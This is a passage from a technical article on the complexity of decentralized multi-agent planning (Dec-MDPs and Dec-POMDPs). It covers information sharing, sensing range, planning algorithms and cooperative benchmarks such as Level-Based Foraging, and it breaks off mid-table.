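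**Their answers define a single tiling.** Each agent knows one bit of its teammate's address. If that bit differs from the same bit of its own address, the two cells must be different. In the example, agent 1 knows that agent 2's second bit is 1, while its own is 0. Agent 2 knows that agent 1's third bit is 1, and its own is also 1, so as far as agent 2 can tell, both agents could have cell $(2,1)$. Bernstein and colleagues call a query dangerous to an agent in agent 2's position.

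Suppose agent 1 answered white in one dangerous query about cell $(2,1)$, and agent 2 answered black in another. Both queries could occur in the same run, and the team would then lose a point for naming different tiles for the same cell. The agents must therefore agree on one tile for $(2,1)$ in all dangerous queries, whichever bit of the other's address they have seen. The same applies to every other cell, so these answers form a tiling.

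**The tiling is consistent.** Cells $(1,1)$ and $(2,1)$ have addresses 1010 and 0110, which share their third and fourth bits. If the process chooses the third bit for both agents, each sees a bit that matches its own. Both queries are then dangerous, so both agents answer according to the tiling, and the test phase checks whether their tiles may lie side by side. Neighbours in the same row share their row bits, and neighbours in the same column share their column bits, so the process can test every neighbouring pair this way. It can also give both agents the corner cell. If the tiling broke any rule, the team would sometimes lose a point.

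The two-agent Dec-MDP therefore has a joint policy with value 0 exactly when the board has a consistent tiling. An algorithm that solved all two-agent Dec-MDPs quickly would also solve TILING quickly, and therefore every other problem in NEXP.

A policy that contains a mistake can still be nearly optimal. On the four-by-four board, a given pair of cells comes up in one run out of 256, so agents that follow a tiling with one forbidden pair of neighbours lose only 1/256 of a point on average. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* (2024) notes that even approximate solutions remain hard to compute for Dec-POMDPs.

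### What each agent does not know

A central controller with both agents' observations would face an ordinary MDP and could solve it easily. It would know which two bits the process checks, so it could repeat those correctly and change the others to make the cells appear far apart. The test would then accept any tiles, even on a board with no consistent tiling.

Together the two agents see the whole state, but neither can use what the other has seen. Each must choose a tile that fits every address its teammate might have received, so they have to solve the puzzle for the whole board. *Solving Hierarchical Information-Sharing Dec-POMDPs* partly attributes the worst-case results to a "silent coordination dilemma". Garrido-Merchán explains the jump from PSPACE to NEXP by the lack of a common belief state, which joint observability does not provide.

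### No end to the task

With an infinite horizon, the general problem is undecidable, so no algorithm can answer every instance correctly. This was already known for POMDPs, which are Dec-POMDPs with one agent, under several definitions of long-term reward. Bernstein and colleagues extend the result to two-agent Dec-MDPs by adding an agent that observes the state but cannot affect anything.

Discounting makes approximate answers possible because rewards far in the future count for very little. A planner can cut the task off after enough steps and solve the remaining finite problem, though this may still take very long. Garrido-Merchán lists even the approximate POMDP problem as undecidable without discounting.

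### Proven and conjectured limits

No polynomial-time algorithm can solve all finite-horizon Dec-MDPs, even with two agents. This does not depend on any unproven assumption, because P is provably smaller than EXP, and therefore than NEXP. The corresponding statement for POMDPs is still a conjecture, since nobody has proved that P and PSPACE differ.

Bernstein and colleagues show that solving Dec-MDPs takes more than exponential time in the worst case if EXP and NEXP differ, which most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved. Garrido-Merchán notes that Dec-MDPs cannot be converted in polynomial time into POMDPs of polynomial size unless PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are all the same class.

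A recent breakthrough leaves these results intact. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which said that the logic problem 3-SAT requires exponential time. On the blog Computational Complexity, Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that this also gives a faster way to simulate nondeterministic machines. An ordinary computer can reproduce $T$ nondeterministic steps in time

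$$2^{O\left(T (\log\log T)^3 / \sqrt{\log T}\right)}.$$

For a problem in NEXP, $T$ is exponential in the length of the input, so the square root in the denominator grows only polynomially and the bound is still doubly exponential. The bound does not settle whether EXP and NEXP differ. The proof that Dec-MDPs are NEXP-hard does not rely on the refuted hypothesis.

All these results assume that the planner knows the model. They also matter for learning, because a learner with unlimited data could at best recover the complete model, and would still have to find a good joint policy.

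But NEXP-hardness describes an infinite family of tasks, and a benchmark contains only a few of them. Many Dec-MDPs are easy, including every MMDP, and a task with a complicated observation function may still have a simple optimal policy. In the warehouse with ten bays, for example, a planner could exploit that the crate never moves and that only two aisles need searching. The complexity class of the general model does not imply that this task, or any other single benchmark, is hard.

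## Restrictions and information sharing that do lower the complexity

Planning for a team becomes easier in the worst case if the agents affect each other in fewer ways or share what they observe. With either change, the complexity depends on whether the task is a Dec-MDP, unlike in the general problem.

### Agents connected only by the reward

The classification by Goldman and Zilberstein starts from a state with one part per agent, $s = (s_1, s_2)$. For their two robots that try to meet on a grid, each part is one robot's position. Transitions are independent if each part changes on its own:

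$$P(s_1', s_2' \mid s_1, s_2, a_1, a_2) = P_1(s_1' \mid s_1, a_1)\, P_2(s_2' \mid s_2, a_2).$$

Observations are independent if each agent's observation depends only on its own action and its own part of the state:

$$O(o_1, o_2 \mid s, a_1, a_2, s') = O_1(o_1 \mid s_1, a_1, s_1')\, O_2(o_2 \mid s_2, a_2, s_2').$$

The meeting robots satisfy both conditions. A robot may fail to move, but the chance of this does not depend on its teammate. Their transitions would be dependent if both robots could push the same obstacle from opposite sides, and their observations would be dependent if one could switch on a flashlight that changed what the other saw.

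With more agents, each product has one factor per agent. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (2012) notes that the two conditions are the same if the state consists only of the agents' local observations.

The agents still depend on each other through the reward, since the robots succeed only if they are in the same place. If the reward were also a sum of separate individual rewards, a Dec-MDP would split into one ordinary MDP per agent. *Agent Interactions in Decentralized Environments* (Allen, 2009) gives the example of Mars rovers that move and collect samples separately. Only the reward connects them, because a second sample of the same material is worth less than a new one.

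### Why the current local state is enough

An agent in a Dec-MDP need not know its own part of the state. For example, two robots might have cameras that show only each other. If observations are independent, however, each agent's observation determines its own part of the state. Suppose robot 1 could receive the same observation $o_1$ in two different positions. Robot 2's observation $o_2$ does not depend on robot 1's position, so the pair $(o_1, o_2)$ could occur in both cases. The mapping $J$ would then have to assign two states to one pair, which is impossible. Goldman and Zilberstein proved this result for tasks with both kinds of independence, and Allen showed that independent observations alone are sufficient.

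Each robot therefore knows its own position, and it gains nothing by remembering earlier ones. They do not affect where it can go next, and they are no evidence about its teammate, which moves and observes independently. If the starting state and the joint policy are known, the probability that robot 2 is in a given cell at step 7 is the same whatever has happened to robot 1. An optimal local policy therefore needs only the current local state and the time step:

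$$\delta_i : S_i \times \{0, \dots, T-1\} \to A_i.$$

This makes policies much shorter. An agent with two possible observations and ten steps would otherwise need a table with 1,023 entries. If its observation identifies its local state, it needs 19 entries, one for the first step and two for each of the other nine. With two actions, there are $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ such tables instead of $2^{1023}$.

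A nondeterministic machine can guess these short tables and check their value in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard because it includes the map-colouring problem, where the agents can receive their countries independently and only the reward depends on both. The problem is therefore NP-complete, which is provably easier than NEXP-complete.

The tiling reduction does not work here because it relies on agents remembering addresses that the process does not store. If optimal agents need no memory, their local states have to contain the addresses. A board with 1.1 trillion cells would then need 1.1 trillion local states per agent, so the input would no longer be short.

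Goldman and Zilberstein exclude features that both agents observe but neither controls, such as the weather. If two agents chose their routes according to the weather, each could infer something about where the other is today from yesterday's weather, so memory could be useful again.

### How little dependence brings the difficulty back

*Complexity of Decentralized Control* (Allen and Zilberstein, 2009) examines agents that are slightly less independent. Dec-MDPs in which only the rewards are independent are still NEXP-complete. So are two more restricted models, even though every agent in them knows its own local state and has its own reward function.

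In one model, certain events in one agent's history change the outcome of another agent's actions. For example, one agent may have to finish a task before the other can succeed at the next. The problem is NEXP-complete if the number of dependencies can grow in proportion to the number of states, but it is in NP if the number grows only logarithmically. An existing algorithm takes time exponential in the number of dependencies, which is manageable when a task with a thousand states has about ten.

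In the other model, agents affect only which actions are available to each other. Allen and Zilberstein describe two people who share only a rowboat for crossing a stream. If one takes it across, the other can no longer use it. The missing boat is also evidence of what the first person did, so one agent's history again carries information about the other's. These complexity results are for the worst case, but specialised methods have solved many tasks of both kinds in reasonable time.

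### Tasks with a goal

In a goal-oriented Dec-MDP, every action has a cost, and the team earns an additional reward if it is in a goal state when time runs out. Goldman and Zilberstein show that planning remains NEXP-complete under this restriction alone, because the tiling task becomes goal-oriented if consistent answers lead to a goal state.

Solving a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations is P-complete if there is one goal state and all actions cost the same, except that waiting at the goal is free. For example, two rovers that have to meet at their lander can each plan the quickest route by solving an ordinary MDP.

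This argument holds only if the route that is quickest on average also gives the best chance of arriving on time. Suppose a rover has eight steps to arrive. A shortcut takes one step half the time and otherwise traps the rover for all eight, while a safe route always takes five. The shortcut averages 4.5 steps but halves the chance of arriving on time. Whether the risk is worthwhile depends on the reward and on how likely the other rover is to arrive.

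With several possible meeting places, planning is P-complete if no rover ever benefits from changing its goal. The planner finds each rover's best route to every meeting place and chooses the place with the highest joint value. The condition requires that, wherever a rover might end up on the way there, continuing is worth at least as much as heading for another place. This can fail if, for example, a rover slips and ends up near another meeting place that its teammate may also reach.

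### Independence without joint observability

The drop to NP also depends on joint observability. Nair and colleagues introduced the network distributed POMDP (ND-POMDP) in 2005 for teams whose transitions and observations are independent but whose combined observations need not reveal the state. *A Sufficient Statistic for Influence in Structured Multiagent Environments* (2019) explains that each agent's observations can depend on a shared factor that no agent can influence, such as an intruder's location.

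The warehouse search has this structure if the robots cannot see each other. Until they lift the crate, each robot moves only itself and the crate stays where it is. At a sight range of 0, a robot still needs its history to search a dead-end aisle, even though it always knows its own position.

In 2004, Goldman and Zilberstein conjectured that optimal policies for independent Dec-POMDPs depend on the whole sequence of observations, but they left open whether the problem is easier than NEXP. The problem is PSPACE-hard, because adding a second agent with one local state and one action turns any POMDP into an independent Dec-POMDP. Allen and Zilberstein's 2009 results do not settle where the problem lies between PSPACE and NEXP, because they concern agents that are not fully independent.

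### Free communication

Pynadath and Tambe add a round of messages to every step, after the agents observe and before they act. Messages reach all agents instantly and without errors. If messages are free and agents can send their complete observations, no communication policy does better than sending them. Agents that know everyone's observations can always work out what they would have known under another policy, and act accordingly.

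All the problems in this table are complete for the class shown:

| Communication | MMDP | Dec-MDP | Dec-POMDP | No observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Possible, with any cost | P | NEXP | NEXP | NP |
| Free | P | P | PSPACE | NP |

The problems in the second row are no easier than those in the first because the penalty for sending messages may be too high for agents to use them. In the third row, free messages turn a Dec-MDP into an MMDP and a Dec-POMDP into a POMDP. Dec-MDPs and Dec-POMDPs have the same complexity without communication, but free messages place them in P and PSPACE respectively, which most researchers believe to be different classes.

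In the corridor where each agent stays in its own half, agents with a sight range of 2 and free communication always know where the food is. At a range of 1, they may also have to remember where they looked earlier. Pynadath and Tambe therefore see an advantage in adding sensors until the team can jointly observe the state. But lower complexity does not imply a higher return, since removing all sensors lowers the complexity from NEXP to NP and usually leaves the team worse off.

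Goldman and Zilberstein study a Dec-MDP in which all messages cost the same and agents always exchange them jointly. An optimal agent then sends either its latest observation or nothing. For example, the two rescuers with the coin and the light can raise their expected score from 0 to 10 by exchanging observations, so the exchange is worthwhile if it costs less than 10. Finding the best policy for acting and communicating remains NEXP-complete in general. With independent transitions and observations it is NP-complete, because each agent needs to know only the last state the agents shared, its own local state and the time.

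### Delayed sharing

Even a one-step delay in communication can make planning harder. In the map-colouring problem, the agents have to choose their colours before a delayed message arrives, so the problem is still NP-hard. With instant messages, they could look up an acceptable pair of colours.

For longer tasks, a planner can imagine a coordinator that knows only the information that all the agents share. The coordinator gives each agent a rule that maps the agent's latest observations to actions, because it lacks those observations and can't choose the actions directly. Garrido-Merchán credits Nayyar and colleagues (2013) with proving that this turns a team problem with partially shared histories into a single-agent POMDP without changing its value.

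But the coordinator may have to choose from a huge number of rules. Suppose two agents each have two possible observations and two actions, and all observations become common knowledge after $d$ steps. Each agent then has $2^d$ possible sequences of private observations, so the number of possible rules per agent is

$$2^{2^d}.$$

Without a delay, the coordinator chooses among four joint actions. With a one-step delay, it chooses among 16 pairs of rules, and with a three-step delay, among 65,536. If the delay is as long as the task, shared information arrives too late to use, so the coordinator has to choose complete policies in advance.

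When agents in a Dec-MDP share their observations with a one-step delay, the shared observations reveal the previous state. The agents know each other's policies, so they can work out the previous joint action. A policy then needs only the previous state, the previous joint action, the agent's latest observation and the time step. Such a policy is short enough for a nondeterministic machine to guess and check, so planning is NP-complete rather than NEXP-complete. For a Dec-POMDP with the same delay, planning is PSPACE-hard, because adding a second agent with no influence to a POMDP does not make planning easier.

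### Learning with shared information

*Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) extends this approach to agents that have to learn the model. It covers partially observable stochastic games, which include Dec-POMDPs but also allow each agent to have its own reward. The results require some information sharing and sufficiently informative observations. In its usual form, the second requirement is that any two beliefs $b$ and $b'$ satisfy

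$$\|\mathbf{O}^{\top} b - \mathbf{O}^{\top} b'\|_1 \geq \kappa\, \|b - b'\|_1,$$

where $\mathbf{O}$ contains the probability of each joint observation in each state, $\kappa$ is a positive constant, and the bars stand for the sum of absolute differences. If two beliefs about the state differ, their predictions of the next joint observation must also differ by at least a fixed fraction of that amount.

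A Dec-MDP satisfies this with $\kappa = 1$, the highest possible value, because no two states produce the same joint observation. Solving it without communication is still NEXP-complete, so informative observations do not remove the need for sharing. Sharing alone is not enough, because a team that shares everything may still have to solve a PSPACE-hard POMDP.

When observations are informative, old ones soon have little effect on the belief, so the agents can keep a short window of recent information instead of the full history. For several standard forms of sharing, the paper shows that planning takes quasi-polynomial time, which is slower than polynomial but much faster than exponential. For example, if $n = 1{,}024$, then $n^{\log_2 n}$ is $2^{100}$, while $2^n$ is $2^{1024}$. The paper's learning algorithm also needs only quasi-polynomial time and data. These bounds can still be far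 too large for practical use.

The planning result is about finding an approximate equilibrium, where no agent can gain much by changing its policy alone. For a team, such an equilibrium may be much worse than the best joint policy. Suppose two rescuers earn 10 if both go left, 5 if both go right and 0 if they split up. Both going right is an equilibrium, because a rescuer who switched alone would reduce the reward to 0. An efficient method for finding equilibria therefore does not contradict the NP-hardness of finding the best joint policy.

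It is unclear whether quasi-polynomial time is optimal. Lower bounds can no longer rely on the exponential-time hypothesis because of the October 2026 refutation that Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

### Sharing within a limited distance

Agents can also share information only with those nearby. *Locally Interdependent Multi-Agent MDP* (DeWeese and Qu, 2024) models agents that have independent transitions and move at most one unit per step. Two agents affect each other's rewards only when they are within a distance $\mathcal{R}$ of each other. Agents connected directly or through a chain of others, with each link no longer than a visibility distance $\mathcal{V}$, form a group and know each other's states.

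In their Amalgam Policy, each group acts as if no other agents existed and follows the optimal policy for its own members. A planner can compute this efficiently if the groups stay small. Agents in different groups are more than $\mathcal{V}$ apart, and the distance between them shrinks by at most two units per step. They therefore cannot affect each other's rewards for at least

$$c = \left\lfloor \frac{\mathcal{V} - \mathcal{R}}{2} \right\rfloor$$

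steps. With a discount factor of 0.9 and $\mathcal{R} = 2$, a visibility of 10 gives $c = 4$, and rewards that far ahead count for about 66% of their value. A visibility of 22 gives $c = 10$ and reduces this to about 35%. The loss from ignoring other groups therefore shrinks exponentially as visibility increases. *Thinking Beyond Visibility* (2025) extends the model to agents that can also affect the transitions of others nearby.

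## What a shorter sensing range does to the best policy and to the search for it

If a shorter sight range only removes information from each agent's view, the best achievable return can only fall or stay the same. The shorter range can make the search for the best policy either easier or harder.

### Why the optimum cannot rise

Suppose each agent's short-range observation is a function of its long-range one, $o_i^{\text{short}} = f_i(o_i^{\text{long}})$. On a grid, for example, shortening the range from 2 to 1 deletes the outer ring of the five-by-five window. A team with the longer range can then imitate any short-range joint policy $\pi$. Each agent applies $f_i$ to every observation in its history and acts as $\pi_i$ prescribes for the result:

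$$\tilde\pi_i(o_i^0, \dots, o_i^t) = \pi_i\big(f_i(o_i^0), \dots, f_i(o_i^t)\big).$$

Both teams start from the same distribution over states, so their filtered observations and first actions also have the same distribution. The sight range does not affect transitions, so the same holds for the next state, and for every step after that. The two teams therefore earn the same expected return. If $\pi$ is the best short-range policy, this gives

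$$V^*_{\text{long}} \geq V(\tilde\pi) = V^*_{\text{short}}.$$

*Role of Externally Provided Randomness in Stochastic Teams and Zero-sum Team Games* (2021) makes the same argument with nested sets, since a team that receives more information can still use every decision rule it had before. The new rules that the information allows may not improve the team's performance. In the divided corridor, for example, each agent already knows the state at a range of 4, so increasing the range to 5 does not help.

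The argument also covers noise. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) defines a garbling as a sensor whose readings can be generated from another sensor's readings using fixed probabilities. David Blackwell proved that replacing a sensor with a garbling of it never raises a single decision maker's expected utility, because the decision maker could always add the noise to the clearer readings. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) extends this to team problems that can be rewritten so that no observation depends on earlier actions. One set of sensors is at least as good as another in every such problem if and only if each player's sensor in the second set is a garbling of the same player's sensor in the first, where the players may share the random numbers that produce the noise.

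The words "for each player" matter because a device that combined the two rescuers' coin and light signals and showed each of them the victim's door would raise the best expected score from 0 to 10 without adding to the team's pooled information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) also gives an example in which an arbitrary garbling of the players' observations raises their shared payoff.

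### When the argument fails

The two sensors' observations may not be nested. For example, a robot might exchange a sensor that covers one cell in every direction for a beam that covers five cells straight ahead. It can then no longer see what is beside it, so it cannot imitate every policy that relied on the old sensor. If the new sensor also drains the battery faster, the transitions change too, and a team with the new sensor faces a different task from a team with the old one.

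The proof also requires that the agent can use the filtered policy $\tilde\pi_i$. This holds for reactive policies, because the agent only has to filter its current observation, and for policies that use the last $k$ observations. It can fail when the size of the policy is limited. Suppose every cell in view is either empty or full, and an agent looks up its action in a table with 512 entries. The table has room for every pattern of nine cells, but 25 cells have 33,554,432 patterns. A neural network of fixed size may have a similar problem, since it has to learn which inputs to ignore. Even if the network can represent the best policy, training may not find it.

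### How the number of policies grows

A deterministic local policy fixes one action for every observation history. Suppose an agent has $A$ actions, $O \geq 2$ possible observations and a horizon of $T$ steps, and takes its first action before observing anything. It then has $1 + O + \dots + O^{T-1}$ histories, and the number of its policies is

$$A^{(O^T - 1)/(O - 1)}.$$

For two agents with two actions each and a horizon of 3, the numbers are:

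| Observations per agent | Histories per agent | Policies per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (open-loop) | 3 | 8 | 64 |
| 2 | 7 | 128 | 16,384 |
| 4 | 21 | 2,097,152 | about 4.4 trillion |

If a shorter range merges four observations into two, each of the 128 short-range policies corresponds to one of the 2,097,152 long-range policies. When some optimal long-range policy treats the merged observations alike, the best short-range policy is just as good, and a planner has far fewer policies to search.

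More observations also add computation for planners that do not enumerate all policies. *Improved Memory-Bounded Dynamic Programming for Decentralized POMDPs* (Seuken and Zilberstein, 2012) discusses a planner that builds policy trees from the last step backwards and keeps only a few per agent. To extend the trees by one step, it combines each action with every way of assigning a kept tree to each observation. With 2 actions, 5 observations and 5 kept trees, this produces $2 \cdot 5^5 = 6{,}250$ new trees per agent, or 39,062,500 pairs to evaluate. With 2 observations, there would be 2,500 pairs.

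Their improved planner considers only the most likely observations when it builds the trees, and fills in the other branches by local search. If the observations it considers always have a combined probability of at least $\varepsilon$, the resulting loss is at most

$$T^2 (1 - \varepsilon)(R_{\max} - R_{\min}).$$

With ten steps and $\varepsilon = 0.99$, this equals the difference between the highest and lowest reward for a single step.

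However, fewer observations can also make the search harder, because agents may need to remember more. Consider an agent with two actions, four possible observations and ten steps, whose current observation contains everything it needs. Its policy specifies one action for the first step and one for each observation at each of the nine later steps. That is 37 choices, so there are $2^{37}$, or about 137 billion, policies. If a shorter range leaves the agent with two possible observations but makes its whole history relevant, its policy must specify an action for each of 1,023 histories, so there are $2^{1023}$ policies.

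### Food on the left or the right

A small example separates the effect on the return from the effect on the search. Food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Two agents each choose a side at the same time, and the team earns 1 if both go to the food and 0 otherwise.

| Who sees the food | Model | Joint policies | Best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agents | MMDP | 16 | 1 |
| One agent | Dec-MDP | 8 | 1/2 |
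| Neither agent | Dec-POMDP, not a Dec-MDP | 4 | 1/2 |

If only one agent sees the food, the other's choice cannot depend on where the food is. The blind agent is therefore on the correct side half the time, and the agent that sees the food cannot make up for this. If neither sees the food, they can agree to go left, which also succeeds half the time. Blinding one agent therefore halves the return, and blinding the other as well does not lower it further but halves the number of joint policies.

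Now suppose the blind agent can wait for one step and watch its teammate. The teammate goes to the food, and the blind agent follows. They always succeed, but one step later, so the value is the discount factor $\gamma$. Waiting is better than guessing if $\gamma$ is above 1/2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, waiting raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9.

The second agent never sees the food in this version. A sight range that reaches its teammate helps it only because it knows the teammate's policy. If the first agent always went left first, seeing it go left would provide no information about the food.

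### What an optimal agent has to track

Like the robots in the warehouse, an agent has to consider what its teammate may have seen as well as the state. For two agents, $i$ and $j$, agent $i$'s multi-agent belief is

$$b_i(s, h_j) = P(s, h_j \mid h_i, \pi_j),$$

the probability of each combination of state and teammate history, given its own history and the teammate's policy. After acting and observing $o_i'$, the agent updates it by

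$$b_i'\big(s', (h_j, a_j, o_j')\big) \propto \sum_s b_i(s, h_j)\, T(s' \mid s, a_i, a_j)\, O(o_i', o_j' \mid a_i, a_j, s'),$$

where $a_j = \pi_j(h_j)$ for a deterministic policy. In the food example, the second agent starts with probability 1/2 for "the food is on the left, and my teammate has seen it there" and 1/2 for the same on the right. If the teammate goes left, the second possibility drops to zero, because $\pi_j$ would have sent it right.

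Seuken and Zilberstein define this belief over states and the teammates' policies. This definition suits a planner that works backwards, because it builds the policy trees for the remaining steps before it determines which histories lead to them.

The multi-agent belief can become very large because the number of teammate histories grows exponentially. But if two of an agent's own histories lead to the same multi-agent belief, an optimal policy can prescribe the same actions after both. Koops (2024), in *A∗ Algorithms for Dec-POMDPs*, uses this fact to group histories without reducing the value of the best policy.

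### A planner that observes nothing

The multi-agent belief requires fixed teammate policies, but a planner has to choose all the policies together. In *Dec-POMDPs as Non-Observable MDPs*, Oliehoek and Amato (2014) describe how to turn this planning problem into one with a single decision maker, an idea they trace to Hans Witsenhausen's 1973 work.

At each step, the planner chooses a joint decision rule $\delta_t$, which tells every agent how to act after each history it may have. The planner does this before the task begins, so it receives no observations. It can still calculate how likely each state and joint observation history $\mathbf{h}$ would be under the rules chosen so far:

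$$\sigma_{t+1}\big(s', (\mathbf{h}, \mathbf{o}')\big) = \sum_s P\big(s', \mathbf{o}' \mid s, \delta_t(\mathbf{h})\big)\, \sigma_t(s, \mathbf{h}).$$

This distribution, which later papers call the occupancy state, is all the planner needs. In the food example, it gives probability 1/2 to each side throughout. The planner is never given the food's location, but it can compute that "wait, then follow" succeeds in both cases.

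The best value from step $t$ onwards satisfies the usual recursion for an MDP:

$$V_t^*(\sigma_t) = \max_{\delta_t} \left[ \sum_{s, \mathbf{h}} \sigma_t(s, \mathbf{h})\, R\big(s, \delta_t(\mathbf{h})\big) + V_{t+1}^*(\sigma_{t+1}) \right].$$

The value of any fixed plan for the remaining steps is linear in $\sigma_t$, and $V_t^*$ is the maximum over all such plans. A plan found for one distribution therefore gives a lower bound on the best value for others. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) notes that this recursion underlies both exact and approximate methods for Dec-POMDPs.

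The difficulty is the number of decision rules, as with delayed sharing. If two agents have two actions each, then after five binary observations per agent there are already $2^{64}$ pairs of rules.

*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) has the planner choose the rules for one agent at a time. The planner takes the first agent's rule into account when it chooses the second's, but the agents still act simultaneously and on their own histories. This preserves the optimal value and reduces the time for one update from double exponential to polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, although that size can grow exponentially with the horizon.

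### Searching with the help of better-informed teams

Multi-agent A∗, which Szer, Charpillet and Zilberstein introduced in 2005, arranges partial policies in a tree. The root specifies no actions, each level adds the decision rules for one more step, and the leaves are complete joint policies. For every partial policy, the algorithm calculates an upper bound on the value of all its completions. It repeatedly extends the partial policy with the highest bound until a complete policy has the highest bound, and that policy is optimal.

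The upper bounds rely on the argument that more information cannot hurt. A planner can pretend that the agents will see more than they really do and solve that easier problem instead. Oliehoek and colleagues prove the ordering

$$Q^* \leq Q_{\text{BG}} \leq Q_{\text{POMDP}} \leq Q_{\text{MDP}}.$$

Here $Q^*$ is the true optimal value. The other three are upper bounds, computed as if agents shared their observations after one step, shared them immediately, or saw the state. Bounds closer to $Q^*$ let the search rule out more policies but take longer to compute. In the one-attempt food example with one blind agent, $Q_{\text{MDP}}$ gives a bound of 1, twice the true optimum.

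The same comparison can measure how much decentralisation reduces performance in practice. In *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Bhustali, Morato and colleagues (2026) found average losses from 0.3% to 10.3% relative to a near-optimal central planner, though these include the effects of imperfect learning.

The original search tree branches very quickly because each level fixes the actions for all histories of a given length. Koops instead fixes the action for one history of one agent at a time. With two actions, each partial policy then has only two direct extensions, but the tree is much deeper. For two agents with two observations and a horizon of 3, it has 14 levels instead of 3.

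### What current planners can handle

Exact planning is still limited to short tasks. In *Approximate Dec-POMDP Solving Using Multi-Agent A∗*, Koops, Junges and Jansen (2024) report that an exact version of multi-agent A∗ reaches a horizon of 10 on Box Pushing, where two robots have to cooperate to move a large box, and a horizon of 6 on a small grid task.

Their approximate version reaches a horizon of 100 by using only the last few observations and discarding unpromising partial policies. A companion algorithm calculates upper bounds by assuming that the agents see the state at regular intervals. On Box Pushing, the best policy comes within 1% of this bound.

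The following values are for a horizon of 100. In Dec-Tiger, two agents listen for a tiger behind one of two doors and try to open the other door. In Mars Rovers, two rovers coordinate visits to research sites.

| Planner | Dec-Tiger | Box Pushing | Mars Rovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koops and colleagues, recent observations only | 170.9 | 2433.5 | 234.1 |
| Peralez and colleagues, one agent at a time | 170.9 | 2366.2 | 255.2 |
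| Sinha and colleagues, no memory | −123.0 | 2228.6 | 252.6 |
| Sinha and colleagues, three memory states | 145.1 | 2410.7 | 253.9 |
| Best known upper bound | 206.4 | 2453.4 | 265.7 |

Given one hour on a single processor core, Peralez and colleagues' planner also found policies for five agents in a version of Dec-Tiger and for seven in a recycling task, both with a horizon of 10. The version that chose all agents' rules at once ran out of time on both problems.

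The last two planners in the table come from *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2026). Each agent has a small number of memory states, and its policy maps the current observation and memory state to an action and a new memory state. The algorithm improves one agent at a time, which takes polynomial time but may end at a policy that can be improved only by changing several agents at once. Suppose a team earns 2 if both agents choose *a*, 6 if both choose *b* and −10 otherwise. If both start out choosing *a* 90% of the time, improving them separately leads to a reward of 2. Sinha and colleagues therefore give high returns extra weight at first, which leads to a reward of 6 in this example.

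Their results show that a task's size is a poor guide to its difficulty. Dec-Tiger has only two states and two observations per agent, but it is the only one of the three tasks where agents without memory do badly. Mars Rovers is far larger, yet memory makes almost no difference there. A shorter sight range might therefore make a task smaller but harder, if agents have to remember what they can no longer see.

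These benchmarks are small compared with many environments used for learning. *Scalable Solution Methods for Dec-POMDPs with Deterministic Dynamics* (2025) notes that general planners often struggle with large tasks, such as several robots navigating a forest, even when actions have deterministic outcomes.

### Learned memories and beliefs

Learning algorithms usually lack the probabilities needed to compute a multi-agent belief, and a recurrent policy has to learn a substitute from rewards alone.

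Pritz and Leung (2025), in *Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, train a separate belief model before the agents learn their policies. The agents act at random while the simulator records their local histories and the true states. Each agent has a network that learns from these data to predict a distribution over states given the agent's history. The agents then learn by a decentralised form of Q-learning that uses their current observations and predicted beliefs but has no further access to the true state.

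Pritz and Leung compared this belief model with two recurrent Q-learning methods on four tasks, and it led to higher final returns on three. In one task, two agents look for the only valuable treasure among three, and an "oracle" in a corner of the grid reveals its location for one step. Before an agent visits the oracle, the model's average prediction lies roughly midway between the treasures. After the visit, its predictions clearly distinguish the three locations, so the model retains information that is no longer visible.

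But agents in this task don't have to work out what their teammates know, because they all receive the same observation. In another of the three tasks, the observation combines everything the agents see. Both tasks test whether a team can cope when all its agents lack the same information, as a single agent must in a POMDP.

The fourth task, HoneyComb, is closer to the food example. Ten agents start in the middle of a hexagonal field with six rewards at its corners, and only two agents know which two rewards are more valuable. The team earns a bonus when several agents reach the same reward. All agents can see each other move, so the other eight could follow the two that know where the better rewards are.

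The belief model did poorly here. Pritz and Leung suggest that this is because it learned from random movements, which contain no information about the rewards. Similarly, if the first agent in the food example moved at random during this stage, the second agent's model would learn to predict 1/2 for each side whatever it saw. The recurrent methods also did poorly, even though they learned while their teammates' policies were improving and so could in principle have discovered the connection.

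## How benchmarks set and shrink each agent's field of view

Most cooperative benchmarks limit what an agent sees by distance, but they measure distance in different units and hide different things. The papers that introduce them rarely state whether the version with limited observation is a Dec-MDP. It is one if the agents' current observations, put together, always determine the state. The classifications below come from applying this test, not from published results.

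### Level-Based Foraging

In Level-Based Foraging (LBF), agents collect food on a grid. Each agent and food item has a level, and agents next to an item can pick it up only if their levels add up to at least the item's level. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard implementation, in which agents see the whole grid by default. The flag "2s" reduces their sight range to two cells in every direction, giving each agent a five-by-five window.

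The task name Foraging-2s-8x8-2p-2f-coop-v1 has these parts:

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 2s | Sight range of 2 |
| 8x8 | Grid of eight by eight cells |
| 2p | Two agents ("players") |
| 2f | Two food items |
| coop | Every item requires all agents |
| v1 | Version of the environment |

The order of the flags varies. Papoudakis and colleagues shorten this name to 8x8-2p-2f-2s-c in their results, while Liao and colleagues put the range last, as in 10x10-4p-2f-coop-10s. If a name has no range flag, the agents normally see everything. The sample code in GitHub's *lb foraging* sets the sight range to the size of the grid, and so does InstaDeep's *Level-Based Foraging Environment*, a version for the numerical library JAX.

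A larger number before the "s" does not always mean that an agent sees more of the grid. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, use these tasks among others:

| Task | Window | Largest share of the grid that one agent can see |
|---|---|---|
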